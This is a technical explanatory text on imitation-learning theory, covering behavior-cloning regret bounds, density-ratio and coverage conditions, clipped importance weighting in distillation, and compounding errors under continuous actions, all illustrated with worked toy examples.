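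The analysis changes if wind pushes the car off the road with probability 0.001 at each step on the road, whoever is driving. The expert immediately steers back, so the recordings now include those recoveries. A learner trained on them errs with probability 0.001 in every state, on or off the road. An error on the road takes the car off it, and an error off the road keeps the car there for another step.

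The expert is now off the road on about 0.1% of its steps because of the wind. The learner is off the road on about 0.2%, half of them because of the wind and half because of its own errors. The largest ratio is about 2, and the bound is

$$HC\mu\varepsilon = 100 \times 2 \times 1 \times 0.001 = 0.2.$$

The true regret is 0.1, because the learner averages 0.001 errors per step over 100 steps. The density-ratio bound is 0.2, twice the true regret, because a proof that uses only the overall error rate has to allow for errors concentrated in the off-road state, where the ratio is 2. The worst-case bound is still 10.

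$C$ can be large even with wind. A second learner might drive perfectly on the road but learn nothing from the recoveries and always err off the road. On the expert's states it errs only during the 0.1% of steps that follow a gust, so its error rate is again about 0.001. But when it drives, the first gust takes it off the road and it never returns. It spends 4.8% of its steps off the road, which makes the ratio about 48 and the bound 4.79. The bound exactly equals its regret because all its errors occur where the ratio is largest and each adds 1 to the regret.

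| | Version A, no wind | Version B, no wind | Wind, learner errs equally everywhere | Wind, learner errs only off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the expert's states | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 0.001 |
| $C$ | infinite | infinite | about 2 | about 48 |
| $HC\mu\varepsilon$ | infinite | infinite | 0.2 | 4.79 |
| $H^2\varepsilon$ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| True regret | 4.89 | about 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.79 |

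The two learners in the wind have almost the same overall error rate, so telling them apart requires breaking down the held-out errors by state.

### Spencer and colleagues' three regimes

Spencer and colleagues use the density ratio to sort imitation problems by difficulty. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so any remaining error comes from the learner's limitations.

In the "easy" regime, the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. With enough data, the error rate falls to zero and behavior cloning recovers that policy. In the "Goldilocks" and "hard" regimes, the class does not contain the expert's policy, so some error is unavoidable. The expert in the "Goldilocks" regime visits every state with at least some small probability, and $C$ is finite. In the "hard" regime, $C$ is infinite.

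Their theorem for behavior cloning in the Goldilocks regime combines the two bounds:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \min\left(HC\mu\varepsilon,\; H^2\varepsilon\right).$$

When $C$ is infinite, the minimum is $H^2\varepsilon$, so the combined statement also holds in the hard regime. They speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice. Their experiments do not test this, because they conclude that the standard benchmarks fall in the easy regime.

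A finite $C$ puts a problem in the Goldilocks regime, but the bound can still be loose if $C$ is large. Suppose the wind blows the expert off the road on only one step in 10,000, and the learner from version A still hasn't learned to drive there. The learner is off the road on about 5.3% of its steps and the expert on about 0.01%, so $C$ is about 530. With an error rate of 0.0011 on the expert's states, the density-ratio bound is about 58 out of a possible 100. This isn't vacuous, but the worst-case bound $H^2\varepsilon$ is much tighter at 11, and the true regret is about 5.3.

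The names of the other two regimes can also mislead. Spencer and colleagues write that an error of order $H^2\varepsilon$ is inevitable in the hard regime without further access to the expert. This is true in the worst case but not for every learner. The learner in version B can fall in this regime, and its regret is only 0.1.

The easy regime requires an error rate of zero. With 50 recordings, a learner whose policy class contains the expert's policy can still choose a different one. Its first error may then take it to a state the expert never visits, so $C$ can be infinite until the error rate reaches zero, even in a problem classified as easy.

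### Why $C$ is unknown before training

The numerator of the density ratio is the learner's state distribution, which is not determined until the learner has been trained. Retraining with more data, a different network or another random initialization produces a different policy, which visits different states. The two learners in the wind had the same expert and nearly the same error rate, but one had a ratio of 2 and the other 48. The density-ratio bound therefore cannot guarantee in advance that, for example, 1,000 demonstrations will bring the regret below 1, unless something else limits $C$ before training.

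After training, we can estimate $C$ by running the learner and comparing its states with the recordings. But if we can run the learner often enough to do this, we can usually measure its reward too, and then we don't need a bound. If we can't observe the reward but the expert can label the learner's states, estimating $\hat\varepsilon$ and using $\mu H\hat\varepsilon$ is simpler. $C$ is more useful during training, when an algorithm can adjust the policy in response to it. Spencer and colleagues do this with a simulator in a family of methods they call ALICE.

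We can get a bound before training by taking the largest ratio over every policy the learner could end up with. In the wind example, the worst policy drives off the road at the first step and stays off, so it is off the road 99% of the time, about 1,001 times as often as the expert. This ratio gives a bound of 100.1, just above the largest possible loss. On the same task, the bound is 0.2 for the learner that training actually produced, but it is vacuous if we know only the learner's error rate.

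Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data with rewards, often assumes a limit of this kind. In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) let the policy change at every step and take the largest ratio of state-action pairs over all such sequences. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, this ratio is infinite whenever any policy can take a different action there, because the recordings contain no example of that action. The density-ratio bound for behavior cloning avoids this problem by comparing only states. This works because knowing the expert's action in a state is enough to tell whether the learner's action matches it.

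In a problem with finitely many states and actions, Le and colleagues' coefficient is finite only if the data give positive probability to every state-action pair some policy can reach. They state that it is finite for any such problem, but it is infinite for the windless road, which has two states.

Even a finite coefficient can be very large. Le and colleagues cite a "combination lock", a problem that requires the right choices in sequence. Suppose the lock has 20 stages, each with two actions, and one wrong action sends the player back to the start. If the data come from a player who chooses at random, the first attempt succeeds in about one in a million episodes. A policy that always enters the correct combination succeeds every time, so the ratio for reaching the last stage on the first attempt is about a million.

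*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a ratio with a similar name that runs in the opposite direction. It divides the frequencies of the policy to be matched by those in the data. If the data come from that policy, the ratio is 1 for every state and action the policy uses. In road version A, this ratio is 1, while the learner's ratio to the expert is infinite. The two ratios serve different proofs. The paper analyzes an algorithm that uses the rewards in the data and lowers its estimate for any action that appears rarely. Its guarantee requires the data to cover the good policy, but not every policy the algorithm might have chosen. A ratio of 1 for expert data therefore does not limit $C$ for a behavior-cloned policy.

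### Step-by-step and averaged ratios

So far, $C$ has compared how often the learner and the expert visit a state over the whole episode. We can also compare them at each step separately and take the largest ratio over all states and steps. This per-step ratio is never smaller than the whole-episode ratio and can be much larger.

For example, a robot might travel down a corridor with 100 marked positions. The expert moves forward one position at every step, so it is at position $t$ at step $t$. The learner does the same, except that it pauses with probability 0.001 at each step. Each action that matches the expert's earns 1, so $\mu = 1$. Over the episode, the expert spends one step at each position, while the learner averages 1.001 steps at the first and no more than that at any other. The averaged ratio is therefore 1.001, the bound is 0.1001 and the true regret is 0.1. But although the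 expert visits position 1 in every episode, it is never there at step 2. The learner is still there at step 2 with probability 0.001, so the step-by-step ratio is infinite.

The averaged ratio is better here, but it is valid only if the learner's error rate in a given state is the same at every step. Suppose the robot also reads a clock. While it is on schedule, it pauses with probability 0.001 as before, but once it falls behind it never moves again. It still errs on 0.1% of the expert's states, since the expert is always on schedule. The averaged ratio rises only to about 1.1, because the rare episodes where the robot gets stuck are spread over many positions. The formula $HC\mu\varepsilon$ gives 0.11, but the true regret is 4.89, as in road version A.

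The derivation fails where it replaces the sum over steps with an average. At position 1, this robot errs with probability 0.001 at step 1 and probability 1 at every later step, so no single $e(s)$ can be factored out of the sum. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) writes the performance-difference identity with a separate policy and state distribution for each step, as this robot requires. The corresponding step-by-step density ratio is infinite, as it should be.

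Spencer and colleagues define $C$ with averaged distributions, but their proof takes the largest ratio at each step. The proof also treats $\varepsilon$ as a bound on the error at every step, although $\varepsilon$ is an average over the expert's states and the error at some steps may be larger. Their theorem still holds as stated for a learner that does not use the clock, because adding up the steps before changing the measure, as in the derivation above, proves it with the averaged ratio. If the learner does use the clock, the theorem needs the step-by-step ratio.

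Another way to handle a clock is to make elapsed time part of the state. "Position 1 at step 1" and "position 1 at step 2" then count as different states, and the averaged ratio becomes the same as the step-by-step one. Anything else that influences the learner's action, such as the previous action in the braking example, can be added to the state in the same way. *Physical AI* lists the length of a policy's history and the number of actions it plans at a time among the things to examine when an imitation policy fails. If an arm executes 50 planned actions before taking a new image, its state has to include the image it planned from and how far through the plan it is.

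Adding detail to the state description can only raise $C$ or leave it unchanged, because the ratio for a coarse state is a weighted average of the ratios for the finer states it contains. A small ratio computed from camera images alone therefore does not guarantee a small ratio over the full state when the policy also depends on a clock, a memory or a half-finished plan.

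## Weaker conditions than a bounded density ratio

The density ratio $C$ is infinite if the learner ever reaches a state the expert never visits, even if this happens in only one episode out of a million and can hardly matter. Other measures of the mismatch are less sensitive, but some of them are still infinite in this case. Others stay finite but add a term for the time the learner spends in such states, which can't be measured from recordings of the expert.

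### Counting unvisited states separately

Choose a set $G$ of states that the expert visits reasonably often, and let $C_G$ be the largest density ratio within $G$. Inside $G$, the change of measure works as before. Outside $G$, the learner errs with probability at most 1 in every state, so its errors there cannot outnumber the steps it spends there. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state and the learner uses the same policy at every step, then

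$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mu H\left[\,C_G\,\varepsilon + d_{\hat\pi}(\text{outside } G)\,\right].$$

In version A of the road example, let $G$ contain only the road. The learner is on the road slightly less often than the expert, so $C_G$ is 0.95 and the first term is about 0.1. The learner spends 4.79% of its steps off the road, which makes the second term 4.79. The total of 4.89 equals the true regret, because this learner errs at every step off the road.

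For version B the bound is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$, twice the true regret, because it counts every step off the road as an error, and this learner makes no errors there. The bound $\mu H\hat\varepsilon$ also distinguishes the two learners, but computing it requires the expert's action in every state the learner reaches. The split bound requires only the recordings, a value for $\mu$, some runs of the learner and a way to recognize a state outside $G$.

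We can also leave out states that the expert visits only rarely. In the earlier example where wind blows the expert off the road on one step in 10,000, $C$ was about 530 and the density-ratio bound was 58. Leaving the off-road state out of $G$ reduces the bound to 5.4, just above the true regret of 5.3.

If nobody can run the learner, the second term has to come from the error rate. Let $G$ be the expert's whole support. The learner can be outside $G$ at step $t$ only if it departed from the expert's action at an earlier step, which has probability at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{t-1}$. Adding up over the episode gives

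$$H\,d_{\hat\pi}(\text{outside } G) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H}(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_{t-1}) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t)\,\varepsilon_t \le H^2\varepsilon.$$

On the road this is 4.95. Adding 0.1 for errors on the road gives 5.05, which equals the middle sum from the worst-case proof. The guarantee is again quadratic in the horizon, and it is worse than $H^2\varepsilon$ if $\mu$ is above 1, because $\mu$ multiplies both terms.

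An assumption about how quickly the learner returns gives a better result. Each stay outside the expert's support begins with an error inside it, and the learner makes at most $HC_G\varepsilon$ of those errors per episode. If a stay lasts $k$ steps on average, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le (1+k)\,\mu H C_G\,\varepsilon.$$

This is linear in $H$ if $k$ does not grow with episode length. In version B, $k$ is about 1. In version A, the learner stays off the road until the episode ends, so $k$ is about 50, half the horizon, and the dependence on $H$ is quadratic again. The demonstrations give no information about $k$ because it depends on the learner's behavior off the road.

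### Averaging the ratio instead of taking the largest

A large ratio matters less if the learner rarely visits the state where it occurs. To use this, write each term of the learner's error rate as a product and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the product of two square roots:

$$\sum_s \frac{d_{\hat\pi}(s)}{\sqrt{d_{\pi^*}(s)}}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\pi^*}(s)}\;e(s) \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_s \frac{d_{\hat\pi}(s)^2}{d_{\pi^*}(s)}}\;\sqrt{\sum_s d_{\pi^*}(s)\,e(s)^2}.$$

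Since $e(s)$ is at most 1, its square is no larger than $e(s)$ itself, so the last square root is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The sum under the other root is the density ratio averaged over the learner's states. It equals $1+\chi^2$, where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the sum of $(d_{\hat\pi}(s)-d_{\pi^*}(s))^2/d_{\pi^*}(s)$ over all states. The regret bound becomes

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mu H\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon}.$$

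Suppose the learner spends one step in 10,000 in a state where the expert spends one step in 10 million, and the two visit every other state equally often. Then $C$ is 1,000. With $H = 100$, $\mu = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the density-ratio bound is 100, which is vacuous. But the rare state adds only $0.0001 \times 1{,}000 = 0.1$ to the average ratio, so the chi-squared bound is 3.3.

The average can be finite even when the ratios have no upper limit. In the earlier example with infinitely many states, the expert visits state $k$ with frequency $2/3^k$ and the learner with frequency $1/2^k$. $C$ is infinite, but the average ratio is 1.5. If the learner's frequencies shrink more slowly, as $\frac{1}{2}(2/3)^k$, the average is also infinite, even though the expert still visits every state.

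Averaging does not help with a state the expert never visits. In the rare-state example, the bound is 316 if the expert spends one step in a trillion in the rare state, and infinite if the expert never visits it.

The square root also makes the bound weak when the learner stays close to the expert. If the learner and expert have identical state distributions, the density-ratio bound is 0.1, while the chi-squared bound is still $100\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$. The chi-squared bound is tighter only when $C$ is above $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)/\varepsilon}$, which is at least about 32 here.

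### Total variation stays finite

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no common support, so it is finite whatever the learner does.

Suppose the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on the step. A policy's total reward is then $H$ times its average reward, and the averages of a quantity between 0 and 1 under two distributions differ by at most their total variation distance. For pairs of states and actions, that distance is at most the distance between the state distributions plus the error rate $\varepsilon$. This gives

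$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le H\varepsilon + H\,\mathrm{TV}(d_{\hat\pi}, d_{\pi^*}).$$

The second term is at most $H$, the largest possible loss. The bound also does not depend on $\mu$, which helps when recovery is impossible. In version C, where a ravine runs beside the road, $\mu$ is 100 and the split bound is 489. The total variation bound is 4.89, which equals the true regret.

The second term of the total variation bound does not shrink in proportion to the error rate, which can make the bound loose. In the first example of a change of measure, the expert splits its time 90–10 between two states, the learner splits its time evenly, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. The learner's error rate on its own states is 0.06, so with $H = 100$ and $\mu = 1$ its regret is at most 6. The total variation distance between the state distributions is 0.4, so the total variation bound is $2 + 40 = 42$, while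 a density ratio of 5 guarantees a regret of at most 10.

| $H = 100$, $\mu = 1$ | Density ratio | Chi-squared | Split, best choice of $G$ | Total variation | $H^2\varepsilon$ | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, no wind | infinite | infinite | 4.89 | 4.89 | 10 | 4.89 |
| Version B, no wind | infinite | infinite | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Wind, learner errs equally everywhere | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 |
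| Two states, 90–10 against 50–50 | 10 | 24 | 10 | 42 | 200 | at most 6 |

The finite entries for versions A and B require knowing how often the learner leaves the road. If we bound the total variation distance by the chance of an earlier error, as we did for the split bound, we again get 5.05 for both versions.

All four measures fail for the car that drives one millimeter to the left of the expert's line, because visiting frequencies contain no information about how far apart two states are. The car never enters a state the expert visits, so the total variation distance is 1 and the split bound counts every step as an error.

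### Covering every policy that training might produce

Like $C$, these measures are unknown until training ends. To get a guarantee before training, we can require the expert's states to cover the states visited by any policy the algorithm might return. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* shows that a method that learns from recordings can fail without such a requirement, and gives two versions of the requirement that are sufficient.

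The paper studies value-based imitation, in which the learner chooses actions by their estimated value instead of copying the expert's choices. The value of an action, $Q^{\pi^*}$ in the performance-difference identity, assumes that the expert takes over after that action. The learner receives a list of candidate value functions that includes the correct one.

Recordings can be insufficient even when the list of candidate value functions is very short. The lower bound uses two-step episodes, about $X$ states and only two candidates. Any algorithm that learns from recordings alone needs on the order of $X/\alpha$ demonstrations to reach expected regret $\alpha$, for $\alpha$ up to $1/8$. If the learner can query the expert, the paper's interactive algorithm, OVI, solves these problems with one query in a state outside the expert's support.

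By a second theorem, a learner whose action probabilities depend only on the estimated values has an expected regret of at least $1/4$ in one problem with three states and two steps, however many demonstrations it receives. Two actions can have equal value while the expert always takes the same one. The values don't favor either action, so the learner often takes the other one and reaches a state that no demonstration contains. For example, a learner that does this half the time and then guesses between two actions there, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, loses $1/4$ on average. Behavior cloning solves the three-state problem after one demonstration, because it copies the expert's choice between the equally good actions.

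Coverage removes both obstacles. *Maximum coverage* compares the state distributions $d^t_\pi$ step by step and requires a constant $C_\infty$ such that, for every policy $\pi$ the algorithm might return,

$$\frac{d^t_\pi(s)}{d^t_{\pi^*}(s)} \le C_\infty \quad\text{at every step } t \text{ and in every state } s.$$

*Average coverage* requires only a constant $C_1$ with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_s \frac{d^t_\pi(s)^2}{d^t_{\pi^*}(s)} \le C_1.$$

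The inner sum is the average ratio $1+\chi^2$ at one step. $C_1$ is therefore at least $H$, and it never has to exceed $HC_\infty$.

The guarantees apply to SPOIL, an existing value-based algorithm that learns from recordings, and assume that the expert is optimal. The table gives the number of recorded decisions sufficient for regret of order $\alpha$, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. $R$ is the reward range. A class of value functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.

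| | Convex class | Any class |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum coverage | $C_\infty^2H^3R^2/\alpha^2$ | $C_\infty^4H^5R^4/\alpha^4$ |
| Average coverage | $C_1^2H^3R^4/\alpha^4$ | $C_1^4H^5R^8/\alpha^8$ |

Let $\ell$ be the total value the learner's choices give up per episode, measured on the expert's states. An optimal expert always picks a best action in those states, so no gains offset the losses in this total. Regret is at most $C_\infty\ell$ under maximum coverage and at most $\sqrt{C_1R\,\ell}$ under average coverage. To guarantee a regret of at most $\alpha$ from these bounds, $\ell$ must be at most $\alpha/C_\infty$ under maximum coverage and at most $\alpha^2/(C_1R)$ under average coverage. The second limit scales with $\alpha^2$ rather than $\alpha$ because of the square root in the Cauchy–Schwarz step. With $H = 100$, $R = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $C_1$ is at least 100, so average coverage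 allows a larger $\ell$ only if $C_\infty$ is above 1,000.

Averaging also helps less when the condition has to hold for every possible policy. On the windy road, the worst policy leaves the road at the first step and stays off, so its ratio is about 1,000 at each of the 99 remaining steps. If the algorithm might return this policy, $C_\infty$ is about 1,000 and $C_1$ is about 99,000, nearly its maximum of $HC_\infty$. Average coverage is useful only when every candidate policy rarely visits the poorly covered states.

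Both constants are infinite if any candidate policy can reach a state the expert never visits at that step. The paper describes coverage as not easy to satisfy in practice.

### Clipping the ratio at 1

Another approach keeps the ratio but prevents it from exceeding 1. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove guarantees for it in a mathematical model of distillation, in which a small learner (such as a language model) is trained to imitate a larger expert. The learner generates its own episodes, and at every state it reaches, it is given the expert's full distribution over actions. They leave practical algorithms and experiments to future work.

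They measure the mismatch with the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} P^{\pi}(\tau)\,\log\frac{P^{\pi}(\tau)}{P^{\pi^*}(\tau)},$$

where $P^\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces the episode $\tau$. This equals the sum over steps of the divergence between the two action distributions, averaged over the states $\pi$ itself visits. Training has to choose among candidate policies, but only one of them generates any given episode. Scoring the others on that episode requires a change of measure from one candidate to another.

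Many common training objectives leave this step out and score every candidate on whatever states the current policy reached. Liu and colleagues construct a two-step problem where this fails. An episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and every policy can choose between actions $a$ and $b$. In state 1, action $a$ leads to a special state. Everything else leads to a neutral state where all policies toss a fair coin. The construction has a parameter, set to 10 here:

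| Probability of action $a$ | Start state 1 | Start state 2 | Special state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $e^{-10}$ | $e^{-10}$ | $e^{-40}$ |
| Good candidate | $e^{-10}$ | $e^{-20}$ | $1-e^{-20}$ |
| Bad candidate | $1-e^{-20}$ | $e^{-10}$ | $e^{-40}$ |

The good candidate behaves very differently from the expert in the special state, but it reaches that state only about once in 44,000 episodes, so its reverse KL divergence is only about 0.0009. The bad candidate differs from the expert in start state 1, which occurs in half of all episodes, and its divergence is about 5.

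Now suppose the bad candidate generates the episodes. Half of them pass through the special state, where the good candidate's divergence is about 40. The average divergence over these episodes is about 20 for the good candidate and 5 for the bad one, so training keeps the bad one. The only evidence against the bad candidate comes from the path from start state 1 to the neutral state, which it takes about once in a billion episodes. The same failure occurs with forward KL, reverse KL, mixtures of the two and versions with a cap on the loss. If the first policy is chosen at random, training selects the bad candidate about half the time after 1,000 episodes.

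The standard correction weights each history (the states and actions so far) by its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The unknown transition probabilities cancel, so the learner can compute this ratio from the action probabilities alone. But the ratio can be enormous if the current policy rarely produces a history that the candidate produces often. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the weight with $\min(1, \text{ratio})$. A history $\xi$ then contributes to the expected score with weight

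$$P^{\pi_t}(\xi)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{P^{\pi}(\xi)}{P^{\pi_t}(\xi)}\right) = \min\left(P^{\pi}(\xi),\,P^{\pi_t}(\xi)\right),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\pi$ is the candidate. Clipping keeps the probability that the two policies share. If the candidate reaches a history in 0.1% of episodes and the current policy reaches it in 50%, the history gets its correct weight of 0.1%. If the frequencies are the other way round, the weight is still 0.1%, and most of the candidate's visits are missing from the score. For episodes of a fixed length, the total missing probability is the total variation distance between the two distributions over histories.

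In the two-step problem, the special state now has a weight of about 0.00005 when the bad candidate generates the episodes, and the good candidate wins by a wide margin.

A clipped score could still miss a candidate's errors if they occur where the current policy seldom goes. A lemma limits how much can go missing. Let $\bar L(\pi)$ be the divergence of $\pi$ from the expert with each episode's total capped at 1, and let $\bar L_t(\pi)$ be the part that survives clipping when $\pi_t$ generates the episodes. Then

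$$\bar L(\pi) \le 64\left(\bar L_t(\pi) + \bar L(\pi_t)\right).$$

The proof compares the candidate with the expert, then the expert with the current policy. Until a candidate's accumulated divergence reaches the cap, its histories are still fairly likely under the expert, so at least $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of its capped loss remains under the expert's distribution. If the current policy is close to the expert, much of that loss remains under the current policy too. For example, if $\bar L(\pi_t) = 0.001$ and a candidate has $\bar L(\pi) = 0.2$, at least 0.002 of the candidate's loss remains after clipping. If $\bar L(\pi_t)$ is 0.01, the lemma gives no positive lower bound for this candidate. The algorithm therefore has to improve the current policy as it runs, which it does by choosing candidates with low accumulated scores more often.

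The cap also makes a change of measure from the expert to the learner possible without a density ratio. Let $K$ be the learner's total divergence from the expert over an episode. The constants in the proof give

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\min(1,K)] \le (e^2-1)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\min(1,K)],$$

so the capped loss on the learner's own episodes is at most 6.4 times the capped loss on the expert's. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to control it, if they include the expert's full action distribution at each step.

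Removing the cap costs a factor of order $B$, a constant that limits how much of a candidate's divergence can come from a few extreme episodes. With $T$ episodes and a finite class $\Pi$ of candidates, the selected policy satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(\hat\pi) \le \text{constant}\times B\left[\min_{\pi\in\Pi}L(\pi) + \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}\right].$$

The formula contains no $H$, but $B$ can grow with the horizon. If the divergence at each step is at most 2, $B$ is 200 in general for 100 steps.

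Clipping handles states that the current policy never visits, but not states that the expert never visits. The guarantee requires $L(\pi)$ to be finite for every candidate, and $L(\pi)$ is infinite if a candidate ever takes an action to which the expert assigns probability zero. On the road the expert always takes the same action, so $L$ is infinite for the learners in versions A and B. A variant of the algorithm that uses the Hellinger distance does not require $L$ to be finite.

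### Covering an opponent's choices

When other players affect which states come up, covering the learner's own policy is not enough. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) study two-player zero-sum games. The demonstrations come from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone, and the algorithm has to produce such a pair. They measure failure by the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response against the other's learned policy.

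Their counterexample has three states. The game begins in state 1, where player 2 alone chooses whether it moves to state 2 or state 3. States 1 and 2 give no reward. In state 3, the players play a small game in which player 1 receives a reward of 1 if both play correctly. That is a loss for player 2, so in equilibrium player 2 always chooses state 2, and no demonstration contains state 3.

Player 1's learned policy is then only a guess in state 3. If the guess is bad, player 2 can gain by moving the game there, even though the same move would lose against the expert's equilibrium policy.

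Suppose the learned policies copy the equilibrium perfectly in states 1 and 2. When they play each other, they visit the same states as the experts, so the density ratio is 1 and the error rate on the experts' states is 0. Yet Freihaut and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, there is a game of this kind where the expected Nash gap is at least $(H-1)/60$. For $H = 100$ this bound is 1.65, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

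The weaker of two coverage conditions concerns the states reached when one player follows the equilibrium and the other plays a best response to it. Its largest density ratio is finite in the counterexample because a best response to the equilibrium avoids state 3. The stronger condition lets the second player use a best response to any policy, including one that plays badly in state 3, so its largest ratio, $C_{\max}$, is infinite.

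Even when $C_{\max}$ is finite, the number of demonstrations needed to learn from recordings grows with it. Suppose the equilibrium reaches state 3 in about one game out of $C_{\max}$. Telling apart two versions of the small game whose values differ by $\alpha$ takes about $1/\alpha^2$ observations of that game, so the number of demonstrations must be of order $C_{\max}/\alpha^2$. With $C_{\max} = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is about 100,000 demonstrations, up to a constant. The known guarantee for behavior cloning grows with $C_{\max}^2/\alpha^2$, which is larger by a factor of $C_{\max}$, and has further factors for the size of the game.

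Freihaut and colleagues remove the dependence on $C_{\max}$ with MAIL-WARM, an algorithm that can query the experts. It first learns how to reach each state at each step while the other player follows the equilibrium, then asks the experts what they would do there. The number of queries grows with $H^7S^3A^3/\alpha^2$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the larger of the two players' action counts.

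## Continuous actions and exponential error growth

The error rate $\varepsilon$ measures how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. This makes sense for a choice between braking and accelerating, but a steering angle is a real number, and a learner will almost never match it exactly. Its error rate is then 1 even if every angle is within a thousandth of a degree of the expert's, and the worst-case bound $H^2\varepsilon$ becomes $H^2$, far above the largest possible loss.

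### Why a tiny difference counts as a complete mismatch

Suppose the expert and the learner are both deterministic and their actions differ slightly in every state. Then they take different first actions from any starting state, so no episode can come from both policies, which means their distributions over episodes are mutually singular.

The density ratio between the two distributions of episodes is therefore infinite. The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$, which Foster and colleagues use because it stays finite, takes its maximum value of 2 whether the actions differ by ten degrees or by a billionth of a degree.

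The density ratio between states can still be finite, for example if episodes start from many different positions and the two policies' states overlap. Even then, with $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound $HC\mu\varepsilon$ is at least $H\mu$, which is vacuous if one wrong action can lose a full unit of reward.

More demonstrations do not help either. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers an expert whose action is an unknown function of a single number between 0 and 1, with slope at most 1. From $n$ exact examples, a learner can predict the action with an error of order $1/n$. Yet for every learning method and every $n$, there are functions for which the prediction is exactly right with probability zero. The proof builds the function from more cosine waves than there are examples, with random amplitudes, so the examples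 leave some combination of amplitudes undetermined. At almost every new point, the correct action could therefore still take a continuous range of values, and any single guess is correct with probability zero.

Rounding actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible again, but it also changes the actions slightly, and a slight change can grow.

### A deviation that doubles at every step

Let the state be a single number $x$ that starts at 0. An action $u$ moves it to

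$$x' = 2x + u.$$

The expert plays $u = -2x$, which brings the state to 0 in one step from anywhere. The state starts at 0 and stays there under the expert, so every recording shows state 0 and action 0. The reward after each action is $1 - \min(1, |x'|)$, and an episode has 20 steps.

A constant learner plays $u = 0.001$ in every state, and a correcting learner plays $u = -2x + 0.001$. Both are off by 0.001 in the only state the expert visits.

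The constant learner's state doubles and gains another 0.001 at every step, so after $n$ steps it is $0.001 \times (2^n - 1)$. After 20 steps this is about 1,049. The correcting learner's state stays at 0.001 for the whole episode.

| $H = 20$, largest possible loss 20 | Constant learner | Correcting learner |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the action error in the expert's state | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Error rate $\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 |
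| $D_H^2$ between episodes | 2 | 2 |
| $H^2\varepsilon$ | 400 | 400 |
| State after 20 steps | about 1,049 | 0.001 |
| True regret | 12.0 | 0.02 |

The quadratic bound is not valid if $\varepsilon$ is replaced by the size of the error, 0.001. The substitution gives $20^2 \times 0.001 = 0.4$, but the constant learner's regret is 12. The proof of the bound requires the learner and the expert to be in exactly the same state with high probability, and here they separate at the first step.

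Recoverability is no obstacle in this example. The expert could return to 0 from anywhere in one step, so $\mu = 1$. What hurts is the learner's failure to correct its own deviation. The constant learner passes 1, where it stops earning anything, after 10 steps. If its error were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would pass 1 after 20 steps. **A thousandfold gain in accuracy buys ten more steps.**

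A useful bound has to measure how large the errors are. Let $E$ be the learner's total action error per episode on the expert's states, which is $20 \times 0.001 = 0.02$ for both learners. We can combine it with the version of the performance-difference identity in which the expert acts first and the learner finishes:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t_{\pi^*}}\left[Q^{\hat\pi}_t(s,\pi^*) - Q^{\hat\pi}_t(s,\hat\pi)\right].$$

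Here $Q^{\hat\pi}_t$ is the expected reward from step $t$ onward if the learner takes over after the current action. If shifting that action by a distance $\delta$ changes this reward by at most $L\delta$, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le L\,E.$$

For the correcting learner, $L$ is 1 and the bound is 0.02, which equals its regret. For the constant learner, $L$ is about a million, because a shift at the first step doubles 19 times, and the bound is about 21,000. $E$ can be estimated from recordings, but $L$ depends on what the learner does after it has left the expert's states.

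### When deviations die out

In the example, deviations grow because the system doubles them unless someone intervenes. Many physical systems do the opposite. Control theorists call a system exponentially stable (in full, exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable) if there are constants $\kappa \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that any two runs of it satisfy

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le \kappa\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \kappa\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

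The runs start at $x_1$ and $x'_1$ and receive the actions $u_k$ and $u'_k$. The effect of a difference at one step is multiplied by $\rho$ at every later step. With $\kappa = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, two runs that start at the same point and whose actions always differ by 0.001 stay within 0.02 of each other.

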